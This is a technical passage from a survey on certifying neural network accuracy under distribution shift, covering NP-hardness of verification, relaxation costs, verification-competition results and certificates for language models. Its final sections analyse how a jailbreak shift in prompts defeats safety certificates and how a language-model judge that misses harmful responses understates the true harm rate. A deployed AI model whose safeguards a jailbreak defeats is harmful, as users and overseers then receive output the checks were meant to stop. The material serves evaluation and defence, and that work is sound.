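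At a distance of 1.2, one classifier's accuracy on the new images ranged from 75% to 90%. The worst-case accuracy at that distance is zero, so a sound certificate for the ball could not have guaranteed any accuracy above zero, although the classifier performed reasonably well on the actual shifts. Because accuracy varied by 15 points at the same distance, even a perfect measurement of distance would have predicted it poorly. Mehra and colleagues found a large gap between certified and observed losses for standard training methods, which they reduced by training on worst-case examples.

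Part of the gap comes from measuring distance at the last hidden layer, where some of the worst-case values may be ones that no image produces. But measuring distance on pixels also leaves a gap. The slight brightening in section 1 gives the maximum total variation distance, yet it may change hardly any predictions. Real shifts can be very large by these measures without producing the particular inputs found in a worst-case distribution.

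A shift can also cause harm that input distances don't measure. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images, and the share of night images rises from 10% to 30%. If nothing else changes, its error rate rises from 3.8% to 7.4%, which we could predict without new labels. If a labelled sample from deployment shows 12%, the other 4.6 points come from different images within each group or a different relation between images and labels.

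Separating a shift in inputs from a shift in labels is difficult because we would like to compare labels at the same input, and the two distributions may have no inputs in common. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses entropic optimal transport, a smoothed version of the transport problem behind the Wasserstein distance, to define a label shift that remains meaningful in such cases. It combines this with the shift in inputs in a single bound on the loss, and gives estimators with proven error limits for both shifts. Estimating the label shift still requires labels from deployment, and with those we can also estimate the error rate itself.

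## Why is there no general method?

A general method would be sound, tight and fast for every network and every ambiguity set. Even the simplest sets rule this out. Suppose that $U$ consists of all distributions on a region $S$ of inputs. The worst-case risk is then the largest loss in $S$ (section 1), so a general method would also solve pointwise verification. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks when the property consists of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs.

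An algorithm is considered fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes". For neural networks, the question is whether the network can violate the property, and the evidence is an input on which it does. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

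### A logic formula written as a network

3-SAT is the classic NP-complete problem of deciding whether we can set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. We can turn any such list into a small ReLU network.

Let each input $x_i$ lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", use the neuron

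$$\max\big(0,\;1-x_1-(1-x_2)-x_3\big).$$

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. To penalise values in between, we add $\min(x_i,1-x_i)$ for each variable, which takes two ReLU neurons. Let $g(x)$ be the sum of all these terms. One final neuron computes the loss $\ell(x)=\max(0,1-g(x))$.

If some assignment satisfies every clause, then $g=0$ there and the loss is 1. If no assignment does, the loss is 0 on the whole box. Rounding each coordinate of any $x$ in the box to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that fails some clause, and that clause's neuron outputs 1 there. Moving back to $x$ lowers that output by at most the total distance moved, and $g$ includes the same distance as a penalty, so $g(x)\ge1$.

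The worst-case risk is therefore either 1 or 0. A fast method whose certificates were always within 0.9 of it could decide every formula, so approximation is hard too. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, any fast and sound method must overestimate the worst-case risk by more than 0.9 on some networks.

The problem is still hard when the mean of the inputs is fixed. Suppose we require each clause to contain at least one true and one false term. This version is also NP-complete, and flipping every value in a solution gives another solution. An equal mixture of the two has mean ½ in every coordinate. The worst-case risk over all distributions on the box with that mean is therefore 1 if a solution exists and 0 otherwise.

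These results concern the hardest networks, which may be unlike the ones people train. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between pointwise verifiers. The contest includes 100 networks built in a similar way from logic formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all 100 cases.

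### Moments, slopes and counts

Some of the difficulty exists even without a network. Bertsimas and Popescu (2005) proved in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* that it is NP-hard to compute the largest probability that a random vector with known moments up to order $k$ falls in a given set. This holds for $k\ge4$ if the vector can take any real values, and for $k\ge2$ if its coordinates cannot be negative.

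The dual explains the first result. With fourth moments, the function $h$ that must stay above the loss is a polynomial of degree 4 in all the inputs, and deciding whether such a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard. The second result applies to images, because pixel values cannot be negative. Excluding negative inputs tightened the bound for a single neuron in section 2, but finding the exact improvement is hard in general when there are many inputs.

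Bertsimas and Popescu also found a fast algorithm for the case where we know only the mean and covariance and the inputs are unrestricted. It finds the tight bound when the failure set is a union of convex pieces, provided that we can minimise convex quadratic functions over each piece. The failure set of a ReLU network has this form, but the algorithm has to handle each piece, and a network with 100 neurons can have up to $2^{100}$ of them.

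The Lipschitz certificates of section 6 avoid searching for bad inputs, but they require the network's Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope. *Lipschitz Regularity of Deep Neural Networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proved that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. In practice, certificates therefore use an upper bound, such as the product of layer norms in section 6.

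Exact failure probabilities are harder still to compute. If we draw one of the $2^v$ assignments of $v$ variables uniformly at random, the network above has loss 1 with probability $N/2^v$, where $N$ is the number of solutions. Computing this probability exactly amounts to counting the solutions, which is complete for #P, the counting version of NP. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether $N$ is zero.

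The problem becomes easy, though, if we can accept a small error, and usually we can. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can estimate the failure probability of a network of any size to within 0.016, with 99% confidence, from 10,000 random inputs. This sample can't distinguish zero solutions from one solution in $2^{100}$, but that rarely matters for an error rate. Many divergence bounds avoid NP-hardness because they need only the average loss under $P$, or a few other statistics that we can estimate from a sample.

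### What relaxation costs

A verifier that uses the weights can stay fast by replacing the network with simpler conditions that every run satisfies. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives a small example with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons. On the input region considered, the output lies between −33 and 18.9. Passing each neuron's range through the network gives −56 to 32, an interval about 1.7 times as wide.

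The network could output the upper limit of 32 only if the two neurons in the first layer output 7 and 18 for the same input. The first outputs 7 only at (2, 3), where the second outputs 6. The second outputs 18 only at (−2, 3), where the first outputs 0. The ranges don't reflect that both neurons depend on the same input.

Linear relaxations keep some of this information by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. The enclosure is exact if the neuron's input is always positive or always negative. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the upper line is 0.5 too high at zero, and doubling the range doubles this error. Errors in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which makes its enclosures looser and leaves more neurons that could be either on or off. Even the tighter semidefinite bounds in section 3 became looser when the network gained a second layer.

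Verifiers can tighten their bounds by splitting an undecided neuron into two cases, on and off, and bounding each separately. This method, called branch and bound, is exact if it runs to completion, but splitting 30 neurons can produce a billion cases.

Semidefinite relaxations are tighter but need much more memory. The matrix in Kishida's inequality has one row for each input, one for each hidden neuron and one for the constant. The first column of the table gives the total number of inputs and neurons.

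| Inputs and neurons | Rows | Entries | Memory at 8 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 (the digit classifier in section 3) | 97 | 9,409 | 75 kilobytes |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,002,001 | 8 megabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | about $10^{12}$ | 8 terabytes |

Standard solvers repeatedly factorise matrices of this size, and each factorisation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows. Going from 1,000 neurons to a million therefore multiplies the work by about a billion. The conditions that link pairs of neurons also add unknowns, whose number grows with the square of each layer's width.

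A tighter relaxation also doesn't help if the solver doesn't finish. In an MNIST test in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, a semidefinite verifier took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the inputs, partly because it failed to converge on some of them. Running a faster linear verifier first and the semidefinite one only where needed took 72 minutes and certified 36%. The paper reports that at most 48% of the inputs are truly robust. By the argument in section 7, the worst-case error rate over the corresponding Wasserstein ball of order ∞ is therefore between 52% and 64%.

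Marzari and colleagues instead estimate each neuron's range from random inputs. The ranges are much narrower than those from worst-case methods, and the certified perturbations grew by up to 3.62 times. In the simplest version of their guarantee, the smallest value among 459 random inputs is, with 99% confidence, lower than at least 99% of all values in the region. They strengthen this with results from extreme value theory, which estimate how far the true minimum can lie below the smallest sample.

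Sampling gives guarantees with a stated confidence, but the simplest version isn't enough for an ambiguity set, because a distribution in the set may put most of its probability on the 1% of inputs that the sample missed.

### How far verifiers reach

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 the competition grew to eleven teams and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

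The table shows the winner's results on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Digits distorted by a generative model | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 72 of 72 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
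| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The organisers of several benchmarks removed images that a simple verifier could already handle, so these shares are not certified accuracies. The parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the transformers are the hardest networks in the table and among the smallest. Their attention layers multiply activations together and apply a softmax, operations that are harder for verifiers to enclose than a ReLU. There are only 18 VGG16 problems, and they range from changing one pixel to changing all of them.

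The digits benchmark joins a generator to a classifier, using the idea from section 8. The generator slants a digit by an amount that depends on a few learned numbers, and the verifier checks that the label stays correct for all settings of those numbers within a ball. Six verifiers solved all 72 problems.

Networks that developers train to be easy to verify can still take a long time. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, which the organisers of one benchmark ran through α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out, and those alone took 832 hours. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by 2/255, the results for two of the networks were:

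| Network | Error without a shift | Certified worst-case error | Share of images that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 16.5% | 34.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 14.6% | 39.7% | 14.3% |

If every image that timed out is robust, the worst-case errors are 27.4% and 25.4%. The narrower network has the better certificates, but the wider one might be more robust. For the Wasserstein certificates of order 1 and 2 in section 7, we would also want the largest radius the verifier can prove for each image, which takes several runs per image.

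Verifiers also contain bugs, and benchmarks do not always reveal them. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The organisers had already removed most images for which an attack finds a counterexample, so they warn that this benchmark may not expose false proofs. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's results were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic in their proofs, but the deployed network computes with limited precision, so an input very close to the decision boundary can have a different label in practice.

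### What a black box hides

The divergence bounds of section 5 avoid these difficulties because they use only the network's losses on test data. They are therefore the same for a robust network and a brittle one with the same losses.

A method that only runs a network on sample inputs can't certify a useful error bound over a Wasserstein ball. Suppose it tests a network on a million inputs and finds no mistakes. Another ReLU network could give the same outputs on all of those inputs and still err at a point extremely close to each test image. If those points are close enough, the second network's worst-case error rate over a ball of any given positive radius around the test set is 100%. The method gets the same outputs from both networks, so it can't soundly certify an error bound below 100% for either.

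Random queries can't certify a network, because the regions with errors can be so small that the queries almost certainly miss them. Certification needs either the network's weights or an assumption about how quickly its output can change as the input changes. Smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues in section 7, guarantees a limit on this rate for networks of any size, but the guarantee covers only the smoothed model.

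| Approach | What it needs | A network from its experiments | Can it use the network's response to small changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence bound (Weber and colleagues) | Losses on test data | EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet | No |
| Smoothing (Kumar and colleagues) | Many runs with noise | 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Only after adding noise |
| Layer-by-layer price functions (Berrada and colleagues) | Weights and ranges for each layer | 9,972 neurons on MNIST | Yes |
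| Matrix inequality (Kishida) | Weights | 32 hidden neurons on 8 × 8 digits | Yes |

The guarantees in the last two rows can cover inputs not in the test data, such as noisy versions of an image. The bound in the first row accounts for such inputs only by assuming that the network performs as badly as possible on them.

### Certificates for language models

A language model takes a prompt, which is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and generates a response. The largest transformer in the competition's vision benchmark has about 76,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times larger, and most methods that can be used at that size only run the model.

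Divergence bounds apply without change. We draw prompts from $P$, grade each response as acceptable or not, and use the two-outcome formula. If the model chooses its responses at random, we treat each prompt and its response as one outcome. As long as the model and its settings stay the same, the divergence between the old and new distributions of these pairs equals the divergence between the old and new distributions of prompts. The bound is sound but may be loose, because it also allows for changes in the probabilities of responses to a given prompt, which a shift in prompts can't cause.

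Suppose 1,000 prompts from $P$ produce no failures. With 99% confidence, the failure rate under $P$ is at most 0.46%, and the certificate for a Hellinger ball of radius 0.1 is 4.3%. Now suppose 10% of users start pasting in a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat the model's safeguards. If this jailbreak never occurs under $P$, the new distribution is at Hellinger distance 0.23 from $P$, outside the ball. At a radius just large enough to include this shift, the certificate is 14.4%. The jailbreak may work every time, so no sound certificate at that radius can be below 10%.

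Defining a Wasserstein ball requires a distance between prompts, such as the number of tokens that differ. But replacing "with" by "without" changes one token and can reverse the correct answer, so we have to restrict the changes to those that keep the correct answer the same. There are also too many changes to check individually. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 10 million variants that differ in one token and 50 trillion that differ in two.

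Smoothing works for this distance. It hides each token independently with probability $m$ before the model processes the prompt. Two prompts that differ in $t$ places look the same if all of those places are hidden, which happens with probability $m^t$, so the smoothed model's accuracy on them differs by at most $1-m^t$. This bound is concave in $t$, so the argument of section 7 extends it to distributions. If prompts change by $\varepsilon$ tokens on average, accuracy falls by at most $1-m^\varepsilon$. For $m=0.9$, this is 10 percentage points for one token and 41 for five. But the model then receives only a tenth of each prompt, which is too little for most tasks.

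Another choice is to measure distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The competition's safeNLP benchmark does this for two tasks, recognising medical questions and recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, its developers generated variants with the same meaning, partly with a language model, then converted them to embeddings with 30 coordinates and found the smallest box that contains them all. A verifier must prove that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right label throughout the box.

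The winner solved all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the small classifier. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not be the embedding of any sentence, so the 662 counterexamples don't show that 662 sentences have a harmful paraphrase.

### When another model does the grading

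Developers often use a second language model as a judge, because people can't read thousands of responses. The loss in the certificate is then the judge's verdict. Let $J$ be 1 if the judge flags a response and $H$ be 1 if the response is truly harmful. For every distribution $Q$,

$$Q(H=1)\ \le\ Q(J=1)+Q(H=1,\,J=0).$$

The last term is the share of all responses that are harmful but that the judge misses. A certificate for the judge's verdict doesn't bound this share.

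Suppose the judge flags 3% of responses under $P$, all correctly, and misses harmful responses that make up another 2%. The true harm rate is then 5%. For a Hellinger radius of 0.1, the certificate based on the flags is 9.6%, but the worst-case harm rate is 12.9%. The gap between these two figures is more than 2 points because a shift can make the missed cases more common too.

We can account for the misses if people check a random sample of the unflagged responses. If they find no harm in 500 of them, then with 99% confidence at most 0.92% of the unflagged responses are harmful. Taking the 3% as exact, the harm rate under $P$ is at most 3.9%, which gives a certificate of 11.1%. We should add the misses before applying the divergence bound, because if we add 0.9 points to the 9.6% afterwards, we assume that the judge misses no more harmful responses after the shift. That may be false if,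 for example, more prompts arrive in a language that the judge handles poorly.

Some published guarantees for language models cover one fixed distribution of prompts. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. It draws random prefixes for these prompts, including random tokens and altered jailbreaks, and computes a confidence interval for the probability that the model's responses are unbiased. The interval holds only for the chosen distribution of prefixes, so it does not apply to a user who always picks the most damaging prefix.

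The divergence formulas can extend such a result to a set of distributions around the chosen distribution $P$, since they require only an upper bound on the failure rate. But if a user always picks the same prefix, their input distribution may be very far from $P$. If the prefix has probability one in a million under $P$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is at least 13.8 and the Hellinger distance at least 0.9995. A ball large enough to include this user's distribution gives a useful certificate only if failures under $P$ are much rarer than one in a million, and we would need millions of graded responses to establish that.
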